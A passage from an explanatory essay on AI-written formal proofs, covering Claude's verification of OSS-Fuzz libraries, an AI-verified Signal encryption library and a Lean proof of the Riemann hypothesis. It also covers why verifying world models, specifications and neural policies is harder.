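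In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and Theorem, a formal methods firm, report that by October 2026 Claude had proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

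The method starts from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Each test passes arbitrary data to one entry point, a place where other programs can call the library. Claude turned the tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these require the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). This must hold for every input under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing can't come close to covering these inputs, since there are about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs of 16 bytes alone.

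Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The proofs are about the compiled instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor, so a recipient doesn't have to trust the compiler. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point on average, far more than any person could review.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed. In one, a counter could fall below zero and cause a decompression program to write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer would have been unlikely to find it. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

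Anthropic's stated limits are substantial. The proofs cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into each one, and the programs are single-threaded, statically linked (all their code is in one file) and run in a model of Linux. A decompression program that returned the wrong file without crashing would pass. The proofs are also about code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most desktop computers and phones use other processors and so run different compiled code.

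A second project proved more than the absence of crashes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team used AI agents to verify the compiled encryption library of the messaging program Signal. The agents first wrote formal definitions of the processor's instructions and of how Linux runs a program. Using the proof assistant Lean, they then wrote about 1.2 million lines on the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled code matches it. By comparison, the article puts the work on the seL4 kernel at twenty years and on the CompCert compiler at six.

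Computers can now verify AI-written mathematical proofs that people don't yet understand. In November 2026, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Texas Public Radio's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who accepts that the computer has approved the proof but doesn't yet understand it. At least four mathematicians have rerun the check on their own machines, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. This is unsatisfying for mathematicians, but proof-carrying code is designed so that users can rely on a proof by checking it, without having to understand it.

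### Why a model of the world is harder to automate

All these projects had a reliable way to tell whether an attempt had succeeded. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that AI systems learn to write Lean proofs by trial and error, and the proof assistant rejects any that are wrong. No program can check a model of a warehouse this way, because a model that omits forklifts fits the data until a forklift appears.

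They also started from a model that required little new investigation, because a processor, unlike a city street or a hospital ward, has a manual that describes how it behaves. An AI system that translates the manual into Lean can make mistakes, but an expert can check the translation against the manual.

The specifications, too, were easier than those for AI safety. "Exits without crashing" means nearly the same thing for every library, and the fuzz tests had already identified the entry points. When an AI system has to work out what a program should do, its performance drops sharply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which violate rules that are often not stated in the code. Claude Mythos 5 searched for them using several methods, including one in which it had only the source code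 and one in which it was given the violated rule.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The proofs in this experiment were informal arguments that no proof assistant checked, and 21 bugs are a small sample. Some of the bugs may also have been in the model's training data. Still, telling the model the rule made a large difference, and the rules of a compression library are simple compared with a rule against harming people. Metz interviewed Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 framework and now runs a software verification company. Metz also reports that somebody must write the specification before AI can prove anything, and that verified applications may still behave in ways their designers didn't foresee.

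Neural policies are also harder to verify than a software library. A proof about a library can follow the loops and functions that a programmer wrote for a reason. A trained network has little structure of this kind, so a verifier has to bound its output over millions or billions of small input regions. Better proof-writing doesn't remove this calculation, but AI systems might help by writing the controller as an ordinary program that is easier to prove safe, like the simple backup programs of Zhu and colleagues.

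Proofs that take little time and expertise make it easier to work with an uncertain model. Some of the proofs for Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields still needed an experienced user. If an AI system can write such proofs in minutes, an engineer can try a wider range of assumptions and redo the proof whenever a new hazard appears. For the braking car, the engineer could get a certificate for each possible number of failed commands, but would still have to find out how often brakes fail.
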